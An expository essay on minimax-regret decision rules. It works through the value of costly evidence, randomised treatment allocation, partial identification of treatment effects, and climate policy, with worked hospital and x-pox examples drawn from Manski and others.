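*When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) includes the cost of evidence in regret by comparing the decision maker with someone who already knows the state and so pays for no research. A study with a fixed cost $c$ therefore adds $c$ to regret in every state, even when it leads to the right decision. For the hospital, the 80% trial leaves a maximum regret of $0.067+c$. If the hospital must make a definite choice about whether to run the trial, it should run it if $c$ is below 0.067.

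The cost has to be in the same units as welfare. For a medical treatment, Epanomeritakis and Viviano divide the study's monetary cost by the product of the number of patients and the monetary value of the health outcome. If 10,000 patients await treatment and a cure is worth $20,000, the 80% trial is worth up to about $13 million.

A hospital willing to decide at random whether to run the trial would pay slightly more for it. Suppose it skips the trial and gives everyone the new treatment with probability one sixth, and otherwise runs the trial and follows the result. Before the fee, this plan has the same regrets as always running the trial and giving one sixth of patients the new treatment after an unfavourable result. But the hospital now pays the fee with probability only five sixths, so its maximum regret is $0.067+\tfrac56c$, which is below 0.133 as long as $c$ is less than 0.08. That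 limit equals the trial's value to someone who gives the good state a probability of one third.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano apply this reasoning to a researcher who already has one estimate of a policy's effect. The researcher can recommend the policy, reject it, or pay for a follow-up study. Under minimax regret, they should decide at once if the estimate is enough standard errors from zero, and otherwise pay for the follow-up. The more the follow-up costs, the weaker the evidence they should be willing to act on. The conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors suits a very cheap follow-up. For that threshold to be right, the follow-up must cost 0.15% of the first study's standard error if it is as precise as the first study, or 7% if it would settle the question completely.

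They call the break-even cost the A-value. They calculated it for 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout and a follow-up study as precise as the original. The median was about $3,500, but the mean was about $310,000 because a few programmes had very uncertain effects. If the follow-up cost $500,000, their rule would recommend more research on three of the programmes.

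Their cost does not depend on the policy's effect, so it leaves out any benefits people lose while waiting for the follow-up. Including those benefits would raise regret only in states where the policy works, and make waiting less attractive. They consider the omission reasonable when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy.

Researchers can also decide after each observation whether to pay for another. Adusumilli (2023), in *Optimal tests following sequential experiments*, describes the minimax-optimal plan for comparing two treatments when each observation has a cost. The researcher stops once the average difference between the treatments, multiplied by the number of observations, passes a fixed threshold. A large difference therefore ends the experiment early. Opocher instead treats cost as a budget limit, so the researcher chooses the design with the lowest maximum regret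 among those they can afford. This avoids expressing money and welfare in the same units, but it doesn't show whether the budget is worth spending.

### When choices cannot be mixed

If the hospital must treat everyone alike and cannot toss a coin to decide, its maximum regret without evidence is the smaller of $M_a$ and $M_b$, which is 0.2. A perfect test is then worth 0.2, compared with 0.133 when mixing is possible. Following the 80% trial leaves a maximum regret of 0.08, so the trial is worth 0.12 instead of 0.067. Evidence is worth more here because it also removes some of the regret that a coin toss would have removed.

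Manski's *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) separates the two effects. A doctor must either watch a patient or treat them aggressively, and knows nothing about the probability that the patient is ill. Watching has a welfare of 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if they are ill. Aggressive treatment has a welfare of $u$ in either case. Suppose $u$ is 1/2. Without data, maximum regret is 1/2 if the doctor always makes the same choice, and 1/4 if they choose by flipping a coin. If the doctor can observe whether one similar patient fell ill, and treats aggressively only if that patient did, maximum regret falls to 1/16.

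This last figure is easy to check. When $p$ is below one half, watching is better by $\tfrac12-p$, and the doctor makes the wrong choice with probability $p$. So the regret is $p(\tfrac12-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one quarter. The case for $p$ above one half is symmetrical.

But weak evidence can lose all its value when mixing is impossible. A decision maker who can't mix must either follow a weak result or ignore it, while one who can mix can adjust the split slightly. Suppose the new treatment cures everyone in the good state, and the trial is right 55% of the time. Following the trial gives a regret of $0.45\times0.5=0.225$ in the good state, which is more than the maximum regret of 0.2 from giving everyone the new treatment regardless. The trial is therefore worthless to a hospital that can't mix, though it would be worth about 0.009 to one that can.

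Manski finds the same thing when the stakes are lopsided. If $u$ is below about 0.17 or above about 0.83, the doctor does better to ignore the single observation and treat every patient the same way. For example, if $u$ is 0.1, watching everyone has a maximum regret of 0.1, while following the observation has a maximum regret of about 0.2. A doctor who could split patients between watching and aggressive treatment would have a maximum regret of 0.09 without the observation, and could lower it to about 0.07 by watching everyone after a healthy observation and treating about a third of patients aggressively after an ill one.

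## Can minimax regret also refuse useful evidence?

Evidence can be worthless under minimax regret even when the decision maker can mix actions and the evidence is error-free. In *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, Parmigiani (1992) set out to show that Savage's charge of ignoring evidence also applies to minimax regret. He gave an example in which minimax regret ignores evidence but maximin does not. He also proved that in any choice between two actions with at least three possible states, a worst-case decision maker will ignore some experiment, whether they look at payoffs or at regret.

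### A test with a price only under maximin

Such an example is easy to build. Two actions have the following payoffs, and a test can show only whether state 3 is the true one.

| Welfare | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Action $b$ | 0 | 12 | 1 |

If a share $\delta$ goes to $b$, the payoff is $10(1-\delta)$ in state 1, $2+10\delta$ in state 2 and $\delta$ in state 3. Without the test, a maximin decision maker puts ten elevenths into $b$, mainly to guard against state 3, which guarantees a payoff of 0.91. With the test, they can put everything into $b$ if state 3 holds, for a payoff of 1, and otherwise put 60% into $a$ and 40% into $b$, for a payoff of 6 in either remaining state. The guarantee rises to 1, so the test is worth 0.09. Even a test that identified the state exactly would be worth no more, because nothing pays more than 1 in state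 3.

The regrets are quite different.

| Regret | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Action $b$ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Half in each | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Half in each, but all in $b$ if the test shows state 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The lowest achievable maximum regret is 5 with or without the test. The test gives the same result in states 1 and 2, so any plan puts the same share $\delta$ into $b$ in both. The regrets in those states are $10\delta$ and $10(1-\delta)$, and at least one of them must be 5 or more. A test that identified the state exactly would be worth 5 under minimax regret. Partial information can therefore be worth more under maximin than under minimax regret, although perfect information never is.

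If the test is free, someone minimising maximum regret may still use it, because it removes the regret of 0.5 in state 3, but they wouldn't pay for it.

The same construction works for any two actions, as long as neither is best in every state. Without evidence, the maximum regret depends only on the state where $a$ has its largest advantage over $b$ and the state where $b$ has its largest advantage over $a$. If each result of an experiment is equally likely in both states, the experiment leaves the maximum regret unchanged, however much it reveals about a third state. With only two states, such an experiment would reveal nothing, which is why Parmigiani's theorem needs three. The theorem also covers maximin because, with two actions, the guarantee also depends on at most two states.

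### How good is Sadler's defence?

Sadler accepts that such experiments exist, but argues that one can always devise another that a regret minimiser would pay for. This is correct whenever there is regret to remove, because a perfect test removes all of it. Under maximin, however, no experiment has any value in some problems, such as the hospital's choice between its old and new treatments. So Parmigiani's objection to minimax regret concerns particular experiments, while Savage's objection to maximin could apply to every experiment in a problem.

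That is a real difference, but the experiment in Sadler's argument is hypothetical. A person choosing between $a$ and $b$ may have no way to find out whether state 1 or state 2 holds, in which case it doesn't help them much that knowing would be worth 5.

Sadler also points out that a Bayesian, who has probabilities for the states and maximises expected welfare, would refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. The hospital that thought its two states equally likely, for instance, would pay nothing for a trial that was right 60% of the time. Whitmeyer (2024) describes the general pattern: if a Bayesian's prior lies well inside the range where one action is best, information that barely moves the prior is worthless. Some Bayesians would decline the test for state 3 as well. If the three states have probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the test is worth

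$$\min\{p_3,\ 10(p_1-p_2)\}$$

when $p_1$ is larger than $p_2$, and nothing otherwise.

But these Bayesians decline for a different reason. If state 2 is at least as likely as state 1, $b$ is a best choice whatever the test shows, so the result could not improve their decision. The result could improve the regret minimiser's decision, because on learning that state 3 holds they would move everything into $b$ and gain 0.5, yet they still put no value on the test beforehand. A Bayesian who was undecided between $a$ and $b$, and gave state 3 a probability of 10%, would value the test at 0.1. An undecided Bayesian would refuse it only if they were certain that state 3 was false, and the least favourable prior for this problem does give state 3 no probability. Sadler's comparison therefore shows that refusing relevant evidence is not always a mistake, but it doesn't justify the regret minimiser's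 refusal.

A better defence of minimax regret is that it limits how much someone can lose by ignoring evidence. In any state, they lose at most the regret they already have there, and minimax regret makes the largest of those regrets as small as possible. In the example, the person gives up 0.5 in state 3. If $b$'s payoff there were 9 instead of 1, they would give up 4.5, still below the maximum regret of 5. Maximin doesn't limit the loss in this way. If the new treatment cured everyone in the good state, the hospital's loss there from ignoring the 99% trial would rise from almost 40 percentage points to almost 50.

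### When ignoring the data is the only optimum

A person who minimises maximum regret can at least use the free test for state 3. But in other problems they have to ignore even free data, as the maximin decision maker did with the ladder test.

Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, consider a policy maker who adjusts instruments, such as interest rates, to hit targets for outcomes such as inflation and unemployment. The policy maker has noisy estimates of how each instrument affects each outcome, and the loss is the squared distance from the targets. With at least two instruments and two targets, the only plan that minimises maximum regret is to leave every instrument alone, regardless of the estimates.

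Suppose the aim is to raise the first outcome by 1 and leave the second unchanged. Doing nothing then has a loss of 1. If both instruments affect only the second outcome, nobody can do better, and a response to the data that disturbs the second outcome does worse. Now suppose that the first instrument also has a tiny effect $\varepsilon$ on the first outcome. Someone who knew this could turn that instrument up by $1/\varepsilon$, use the other to cancel the effect on the second outcome, and hit both targets. The best achievable loss is now zero, so the policy maker's regret equals the whole loss. But the estimates look almost the same in both cases, so a policy maker who responds to them will, for some such pair of instruments, have an expected loss above 1 in both, and therefore a regret above 1 in the second. Doing nothing keeps maximum regret at exactly 1.

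This argument holds only if the instruments can move without limit and their effects might be close to zero. Montiel Olea and colleagues think economists can seldom rule out small effects in advance. They still recommend a cautious rule rather than doing nothing. The rule responds to the estimates, but less strongly when the noise is large. With one instrument and normally distributed errors, its expected loss is never more than about 10.4% above the loss from doing nothing. For two instruments, they prove a much looser limit of 87%. As the estimates become more precise, the rule's loss approaches the best achievable. They conclude that worst-case regret cannot be the only criterion in such problems unless the policy maker already knows a good deal about the effects.

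Minimax regret can also lead a decision maker to ignore data when they care about something other than the average. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2023) studies quantiles such as the median. Suppose patients' outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the median under an old treatment is known to be 0.6, and a hospital has trial data on a new one. If the hospital never adopts the new treatment, its regret is at most 0.4, because no median can exceed 1. Any plan that adopts the new treatment after some results has a maximum regret of at least 0.6. The hospital therefore minimizes its maximum regret only by ignoring the trial and keeping the old treatment, however many patients took part.

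This happens because the median can jump. Suppose just over half of patients on the old treatment have an outcome of 0.6 and the rest have 0. The new treatment leaves nearly everyone at 0 but produces just enough good results that the hospital occasionally adopts it. Even a small chance of adoption can then push more than half of all outcomes to 0, which drops the median from 0.6 to 0. When both medians are unknown and the trial covers both treatments, Guggenberger and colleagues find that every plan has a maximum regret of 1, so minimax regret gives no guidance. Their measure takes a single median over both chance in the trial and differences between patients. They also discuss measures that keep the two separate.

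### One trial for many kinds of patient

A hospital that cares about the average cure rate can run into a similar problem when it records more about its patients. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, finds that minimising maximum regret often comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better in the sample. The result changes if treatment effects can vary without limit across a personal characteristic such as age. A treatment that cures people of 50 might then harm people of 51. Results at one age carry no information about the other, so the hospital has to decide for each age separately. As it divides patients more finely, more of them fall into groups the trial did not cover, and the minimax-regret plan approaches one that uses no data.

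The earlier hospital example shows how quickly the value can disappear. The 80% trial lowered maximum regret from 0.133 to 0.067. Now suppose there are ten equally large groups of patients, each of which could be in the good or the bad state independently of the others, and the trial covers only one group. Maximum regret, averaged over all patients, is

$$0.1\times0.067+0.9\times0.133\approx0.127.$$

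The trial is worth less than 0.007 per patient, a tenth of its former value, and would be worth almost nothing with a thousand groups.

It is odd that a hospital gets less from a trial because it knows its patients' ages more exactly. Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, calls this result pathological and studies the case where a characteristic's effect has a known limit. Results from one group then narrow the possibilities for another.

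A Bayesian who believed that effects at different ages were unrelated would also learn nothing about one age from data on another, so the problem comes partly from the list of states. But a Bayesian can keep strange possibilities on the list and give them little weight. Minimax regret doesn't weight states by how plausible they are, so the hospital has to decide in advance which possibilities are too strange to include.

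### Data of unknown quality

The quality of the data may also be uncertain. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that with a single instrument and a single target, if the estimate is unbiased, the cautious rule is at least as good as doing nothing for every possible effect. If the estimate might be biased by any amount up to some limit, however small that limit is, doing nothing becomes the only optimum under both maximin and minimax regret. This is because a small positive effect and a small negative one can then produce the same data, so any consistent response to those data moves the outcome the wrong way in one case.

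In *Learning Against Nature*, Che and colleagues consider noise instead of bias. A person wants to know which of two equally likely states, 0 or 1, is true. They see a series of signals, each correct with the same unknown probability, anywhere from one half to 1. They report a probability for state 1, and their loss is the squared distance between that report and the true state.

Savage measured regret against someone who knows the true state. That person's loss is always zero, so under this measure minimax regret and maximin coincide. The signals might be no better than coin tosses, and then only a report of one half keeps the expected loss down to 0.25. A person minimising maximum regret would therefore ignore the signals, however many there were.

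Che and colleagues get a different answer because they measure regret against someone who sees the same signals and also knows how reliable they are. After a single signal pointing to state 1, the best report is three quarters. The informed person would report one half if the signal were worthless and 1 if it were perfect, so the regret is 0.0625 in either case. Someone who ignored the signal would have a regret of 0.25 if it were perfect.

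With two signals, the maximum regret falls to about 0.043. As the number of signals grows, it levels off at about 0.033. For a large sample, regret is highest when the source is barely informative, right about 58% of the time with 100 signals or 50.8% of the time with 10,000. The person can't be sure such a source is better than noise, but someone who knew its accuracy could still learn from it.

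This worst case gets weaker as the sample grows, but a real source may have a fixed accuracy. If that accuracy is above one half, the person eventually learns the true state, but slowly. Their error shrinks exponentially in $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$, where $n$ is the number of signals. Cutting the error from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand therefore takes roughly four times as many signals, compared with twice as many for someone who knows the accuracy.

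This approach gives people a reason to use data they already have, but it doesn't measure how much more data would be worth. With no signals, both the person and the informed observer would report one half, and regret would be zero. The first signal is useful, but it raises regret to 0.0625 because the observer can now exploit it. A minimum standard of quality would solve the problem more directly. If the person knew that the source was right at least 51% of the time, enough signals would bring regret close to zero by Savage's measure too. A large sample would then be worth nearly 0.25 under either rule.

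## What should a policy maker do when more data cannot show which policy is better?

A policy maker with reliable data may still be unable to tell which policy is better, because some of the outcomes that matter may be missing from the data. A quantity is partially identified when even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow it to a range. In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished identification problems like this one from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Manski thinks identification problems are often the bigger difficulty in practice, and his work on minimax regret grew out of his earlier research on them.

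### Outcomes that nobody recorded

The hospital's choice could easily arise from missing data. Its old treatment cures 50% of patients, and its new one cures between 30% and 90%. Suppose the hospital has tried the new treatment on 1,000 patients. It knows that 300 recovered and 100 did not, but it lost touch with the other 600. The cure rate is 30% if none of those 600 recovered and 90% if all of them did.

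In general, let $y$ be an outcome between 0 and 1, and let $z$ be 1 if somebody recorded the outcome and 0 if nobody did. The average outcome is then

$$\mathbb{E}[y]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid z=1]\,P(z=1)+\mathbb{E}[y\mid z=0]\,P(z=0).$$

A large sample reveals the average of the recorded outcomes and the share of outcomes that are missing. It reveals nothing about $\mathbb{E}[y\mid z=0]$, the average of the missing outcomes, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

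$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid z=1]\,P(z=1)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[y]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[y\mid z=1]\,P(z=1)+P(z=0).$$

The width of this range is $P(z=0)$, the share of outcomes that are missing. If the hospital tried the treatment on 100,000 patients and lost touch with the same share, it would know of 30,000 recoveries and have 60,000 missing outcomes. The range would still run from 30% to 90%. A larger sample makes the estimate of each end more precise but does not bring the ends closer together.

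Researchers often assume that outcomes are missing at random, which here means the 600 lost patients recovered at the same rate as the others. The hospital would then estimate a cure rate of 75% and give everyone the new treatment. But some patients stop coming because they have recovered and others because they have died, and the hospital can't tell from the data how many are in each group. Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment.

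A range from 30% to 90% doesn't show which treatment is better, but it is enough to choose by minimax regret, which needs only the two ends. Ranges are often this wide, which is the obvious complaint about working with them. In 1954, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers, but Cochran later decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

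### Outcomes that nobody could record

Even perfect hospital records cannot show how a patient would have responded to the treatment they did not receive. Suppose doctors across a country gave the old treatment to 60% of patients and the new one to the rest, and recorded every result.

| Treatment | Share of patients who got it | Cure rate among them | Lowest possible cure rate if everyone got it | Highest possible cure rate if everyone got it |
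|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| New | 40% | 70% | 28% | 88% |

The new treatment did better among those who got it, but doctors may have given it to the patients most likely to recover anyway. If everyone had received it, the 40% who did would contribute $0.4\times0.7=0.28$ to the overall cure rate. The other 60% could contribute anything from 0 to 0.6, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.88. The same calculation for the old treatment gives a range from 0.30 to 0.70.

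The width of each range is the share of patients who got the other treatment, so the two widths add up to 1. Records of this kind therefore cannot show which treatment is better, however many patients they cover, unless one treatment cured everyone who got it and the other cured nobody.

A randomised trial may not answer the policy question, even though it solves this problem for its own patients by using a lottery to decide who gets which treatment. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives an example from the Perry Preschool Project, an American experiment in which 67% of the children who attended a preschool programme later graduated from high school, compared with 49% of those who did not attend. Suppose a city offers the programme but doesn't require it. The graduation rate then depends on which families enrol. At least $67+49-100=16$%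 of children would graduate with or without the programme. The rate could be as low as 16% if every other family made the wrong choice, and as high as 100% if every family made the right one. A larger experiment would not narrow this range, because it still could not show how the same child would do both with and without the programme.

Assumptions can narrow a range when more data can't. In another of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians put the survival rate under some treatment at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the clinicians treat similar groups of patients, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. A hospital that learned this about its new treatment could give it to everyone, since the survival rate would be at least the old treatment's 50%. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that the groups are similar, and stronger assumptions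 make conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

### How to divide the patients

Let $L_a$ and $U_a$ be the lowest and highest possible cure rates for the old treatment, and $L_b$ and $U_b$ those for the new one. Suppose either treatment could be better, and each rate could be anywhere in its range regardless of the other rate. The old treatment's largest possible advantage is then $U_a-L_b$, and the new treatment's is $U_b-L_a$.

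With these advantages, Manski's formula for the share of patients who should get the new treatment becomes

$$\delta^*=\frac{U_b-L_a}{(U_b-L_a)+(U_a-L_b)}.$$

With $L_a$ and $U_a$ both at 0.5, the hospital gives the new treatment to two thirds of patients, as before.

For the national records, the formula assigns 58% of patients to the new treatment. With complete records of this kind, the denominator is always 1, so the fraction is simply the share of all patients who either recovered on the new treatment (28%) or failed to recover on the old one (30%).

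Under maximin, everyone gets the treatment with the higher lower bound. That is the old treatment for the hospital and also for the national records, where the lower bounds are 0.30 for the old treatment and 0.28 for the new one. Maximin tends to favour whichever treatment doctors already use most, because fewer of the outcomes under that treatment are unknown. If doctors had given each treatment to half the patients, with the same cure rates among those who got it, the lower bounds would be 0.25 for the old treatment and 0.35 for the new one, and maximin would favour the new treatment.

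The records also have very different values under the two rules. Before anyone collects them, either treatment might cure everyone or nobody, so the best plan under minimax regret is to give each to half the patients, with a maximum regret of 0.5. Afterward, the two possible advantages add up to 1, and the maximum regret is their product, which cannot exceed 0.25. The records are therefore worth at least 0.25 under minimax regret whatever they show, or at least half the value of a perfect test. Under maximin, they are worth nothing in advance, because both treatments might cure nobody.

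### X-pox

Manski illustrates the case for division with an imaginary disease called x-pox. Everyone catches it, and it kills everyone who goes untreated. Researchers know that exactly one of two treatments works, but they don't know which, and taking both is fatal. There is no time for an experiment.

A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save either the whole population or nobody. If it gives each of the two treatments to half the population, exactly half will survive, so maximum regret falls from 1 to one half. The community can spread the risk this way but a single patient cannot, because each person takes one treatment and either lives or dies.

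Maximin also recommends an even split here, because one of the treatments is certain to work. If it were possible that neither worked, every plan would have the same worst case of zero survivors, and maximin would give the agency no guidance. Minimax regret would still recommend the even split.

Manski thinks one could reasonably argue for either the split or a single treatment for everyone. The split has a further advantage if some people fall ill later, because the first patients' results show which treatment works.

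A policy maker who can assign probabilities may also want to divide people between treatments. *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski, 2005) includes a case in which the two x-pox treatments have a 70% and a 30% chance of being the one that works. An agency that maximised the expected number of survivors would give everyone the treatment more likely to work and accept a 30% chance that humanity dies out. If welfare is instead the logarithm of the survival rate, which makes extinction infinitely bad, the agency should give that treatment to 70% of people and the other to 30%. Patients choosing for themselves would all take the one more likely to work. Minimax regret ignores the probabilities and recommends an even split, which is hard to defend if the probabilities are credible.

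### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that welfare adds up across people, so moving a tenth of the patients to another treatment changes welfare by a tenth of the difference between treatments. A planner might instead care more about a lost cure when cures are scarce. Manski proves that the minimax-regret choice is still to divide people between two treatments when neither is certain to be at least as good as the other, for essentially any welfare function that rises with the average outcome. But the fractions change. If welfare is the logarithm of the cure rate, the hospital should give the new treatment to about 53% of patients instead of 67%.

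The formula also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. That is reasonable for many medicines but not for a vaccine against an infectious disease, because each person's risk depends on how many others have been vaccinated. The outcome of a half-and-half division is then no longer the average of the outcomes of the two uniform policies.

With three or more treatments, dividing patients between treatments may be unnecessary. Suppose the hospital finds a third treatment that cures 36.7% of patients in the bad state and 76.7% in the good one. These are the same results as giving the new treatment to two thirds of patients and the old one to the rest. The hospital could give everyone the third treatment with the same maximum regret, and so avoid the ethical difficulty that division raises.

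### Should similar people be treated alike?

Dividing patients means giving different treatments to people whom the hospital cannot tell apart, and many people would object that equals deserve equal treatment. Manski replies that a lottery treats patients equally beforehand, since each has the same chance of getting each treatment, and that their treatment is unequal only afterwards. In the x-pox case, giving everyone the same treatment is equal both beforehand and afterwards, but everyone may die.

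Democracies usually want people to receive equal treatment, not just an equal chance of it. For example, Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions pay the same federal income tax. But Manski lists several exceptions, including random tax audits, calls for jury service and the Vietnam draft lottery. The closest precedent is the clinical trial. Medical ethics allows doctors to assign treatments at random when nobody knows which is better, and minimax regret also recommends dividing people between treatments in that situation.

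This is a good reply, though medical trials usually recruit volunteers, and a divided policy would include people who never agreed to take part. Manski accepts that a society may insist that everyone receive the same treatment, and so give up the benefits of dividing. Equal treatment would raise the hospital's maximum regret from 0.133 to 0.2, which the hospital might well accept. In the x-pox case, it would put the whole population at risk instead of half.

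Manski also sees a political advantage in using a mix of policies. Groups that favour different policies can bargain over the fraction each one gets, instead of over which single policy to adopt. To settle on the minimax-regret fraction, they must agree on the list of possible states and the measure of welfare, but not on how likely each state is.

### When the range itself has to be estimated

The formula treats the ends of each range as known, but a policy maker must estimate them from a sample. Montiel Olea and colleagues study this problem with their example of a government that has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries. In the most similar country, the estimated effect is $Y$, with standard error $\sigma$. The effect at home may differ from the true effect there by up to $k$, and the status quo is worth zero.

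Suppose the true effect abroad is zero. The effect at home could then be $k$ or $-k$, and the foreign data would look the same in either case. If the government's plan would give the policy to an average share $q$ of the population, its regret is $(1-q)k$ if the effect at home is $k$ and $qk$ if it is $-k$. The larger of these is at least $k/2$, so no plan can have a maximum regret below $k/2$, however large the foreign study.

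When $k$ is less than about $1.25\sigma$, the best plan is to adopt the policy for everyone if a weighted average of the foreign estimates is positive, and for nobody otherwise. When $k$ is larger than that, infinitely many plans reach the minimum of $k/2$. One of them raises the share of people who get the policy in a straight line:

$$\delta(Y)=\frac{Y+\rho}{2\rho}\quad\text{for } -\rho\le Y\le\rho,$$

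with nobody getting the policy below this interval and everybody getting it above. The number $\rho$ depends on $k$ and $\sigma$ and is always less than $k$. Another plan follows a smooth S-shaped curve, so some people get each policy whatever the estimate. Any average of these two plans also has a maximum regret of $k/2$, which is why there are infinitely many.

The plans can differ noticeably. In one of their numerical examples, $\sigma$ is 3.9 and $k$ is 18.75. If the foreign estimate is 19, the straight-line plan gives the policy to everyone, while the S-shaped plan gives it to about 91% of people. The estimated range for the effect at home is entirely positive, from 0.25 to 37.75, so it seems odd to withhold the policy from anybody.

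Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, among a broad class of minimax-regret plans, the straight-line plan divides the population for the narrowest interval of estimates. They call it the least randomising rule, and think it might appeal to officials who are reluctant to give a policy to only part of the population. Another advantage is that, as the foreign study grows, $\rho$ approaches $k$ and the straight-line plan, unlike the S-shaped plan, approaches the formula for a known range.

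A policy maker can't narrow the choice by ruling out dominated plans, because Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that no plan is dominated in problems of this kind, however strange it looks. Any change to a plan that makes adoption more common helps if the policy works at home and does harm if it doesn't, and the data are compatible with both possibilities.

Once the foreign standard error is below about $0.8k$, maximum regret is at its minimum of $k/2$, so a larger foreign study has no value under minimax regret. It would reduce regret in many states where the foreign effect is far from zero, but not in the states where regret is highest. To lower maximum regret further, the government would have to pay for a different kind of evidence, such as a trial at home.

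Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, consider the same problem with one foreign estimate, but square the regret before averaging it over samples. This penalises plans whose regret varies a lot from sample to sample. Suppose that making the wrong decision for everyone has a regret of 1. Flipping one coin for the whole population and splitting the population evenly both have an average regret of one half. But the coin flip's regret is either 0 or 1, so its average squared regret is also one half, while the even split's regret is always one half, so its average squared regret is one quarter.

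Squared regret therefore favours dividing the population over a coin flip for everyone. Kitagawa and colleagues find that the best plan always divides, even when $k$ is zero and a large enough sample would settle the question. If $t$ is the estimate divided by its standard error, the share of people who get the new policy is

$$\frac{e^{2at}}{e^{2at}+1}.$$

The number $a$ is about 1.23 when $k$ is zero and falls towards zero as $k$ grows. If $k$ is zero and the estimate is one standard error above zero, about 92% of people get the policy, whereas ordinary minimax regret would give it to everyone. As $k$ becomes very large, the share approaches one half whatever the estimate.

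Squaring regret also gives a single plan when ordinary regret allows infinitely many. But it requires the policy maker to treat one large mistake as worse than several small ones with the same total loss. A government that makes many similar decisions might care only about the total.

### One climate for everyone

Climate policy involves partial identification, and its effects cannot be confined to part of the population. Governments could impose different emissions taxes on different firms, but Manski points out that emissions anywhere affect the climate of the whole planet, so dividing emitters between a strict policy and a lax one would not give half the world a safe climate.

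The uncertainty comes partly from the climate models. Several dozen groups run their own models, which differ in how they represent processes such as cloud formation. Historical data have not shown which model is best, and nobody can observe how the climate would have changed under different emissions. Scientists usually average the models' forecasts but have no agreed way to weight them. *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) proposes treating the models as competing possibilities and choosing a policy by minimax regret, which requires no weights.

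They use six models as the states. Each model is represented by how much warming it predicts for a given amount of carbon, which ranges from about 1.57°C to 2.44°C per trillion tonnes. The planner chooses a path for cutting emissions over time. With cuts of $A_t$ and warming of $T_t$ at time $t$, the total cost at that time is

$$\tfrac12\alpha A_t^2+\tfrac12\beta T_t^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the cost of cutting emissions and $\beta$ the damage from warming. The planner compares six policies, each of which would have the lowest total cost if one particular model were correct. A policy's regret under a model is its total cost minus the lowest cost possible under that model.

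*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) adds uncertainty about the discount rate, which determines how much less a future cost counts than a present one. Economists disagree about this rate partly because they can't predict economic growth and partly because they disagree about what we owe later generations. Nicholas Stern discounted future people's welfare by 0.1% a year and William Nordhaus by 3%, which is a large part of why Stern wanted much faster emissions cuts.

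The second study combines the six models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, giving 42 states. The planner chooses among 43 policies, which are the best policy for each state and a policy of doing nothing. The table gives the results for the middle estimate of climate damage, with regret in the model's units of discounted cost.

| Cost of cutting emissions | Chosen policy is the best one for | Maximum regret | Highest possible peak warming |
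|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Hadley model, 2% rate | 0.172 | 1.06°C |
| Middle | IPSL model, 2% rate | 0.273 | 1.56°C |
| High | MIROC model, 2% rate | 0.436 | 2.19°C |

DeCanio and colleagues tried nine combinations of cost and damage estimates. The chosen policy always matched a 2% discount rate and one of the three models that predict the most warming. In seven of the nine cases, it kept peak warming below 2°C even if the most pessimistic model was correct. Without emissions cuts, warming would eventually reach 14.7°C under the Hadley model.

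Maximin would lead to a more extreme choice. Every policy's total cost is highest under the MIROC model, which predicts the most warming, combined with a 1% discount rate, which shrinks future costs least. A maximin planner would therefore choose the best policy for that state. They would pay nothing to learn which state was true, because their policy is already the best available in its worst case. Under minimax regret, with the middle cost estimate, that knowledge would be worth 0.273.

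The 2% rate is probably less robust than its appearance in all nine cases suggests, because mistakes look much more expensive at low discount rates. In one set of calculations, doing nothing costs 0.79% of the present value of future world output at a 5% rate, compared with 0.51% for the best policy. At a 1% rate, doing nothing costs 42% and the best policy 3.5%. The states with low rates therefore strongly influence maximum regret, and the answer depends on the lowest rate included. DeCanio and colleagues stop at 1%, partly because their equations have no solution at zero. If they had included 0.5%, the chosen policy might well have matched a rate below 2%.

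They suggest that people who disagree about the discount rate could accept the result as a compromise, because it limits how far the policy falls short by anyone's standard. But the method compares shortfalls calculated at different discount rates, and someone who favours a 5% rate may not accept that a shortfall calculated at 1% should count for so much.

The list of policies is also short. Each of the 42 active policies is the best for some state, and the planner can't choose a path between them. In the hospital's problem, a mixture had a lower maximum regret than either treatment alone, and an intermediate level of emissions cuts might do the same here. Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, still considers minimax regret a reasonable way to choose climate policy, but notes that the calculations leave out other important uncertainties, including future emissions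 without any policy and the shape of the damage function. They also measure welfare by total world output, which ignores how income is distributed.

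## How can a divided policy teach the policy maker what to do next?

A hospital can divide its patients between treatments, which is impossible for climate policy because everyone shares one climate. New patients arrive every year, so the hospital can use this year's results to decide how to treat next year's patients. Adaptive diversification means choosing how to divide each new group based on the results from earlier groups. In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, Manski (2007) proposes doing this by applying minimax regret to one group at a time.

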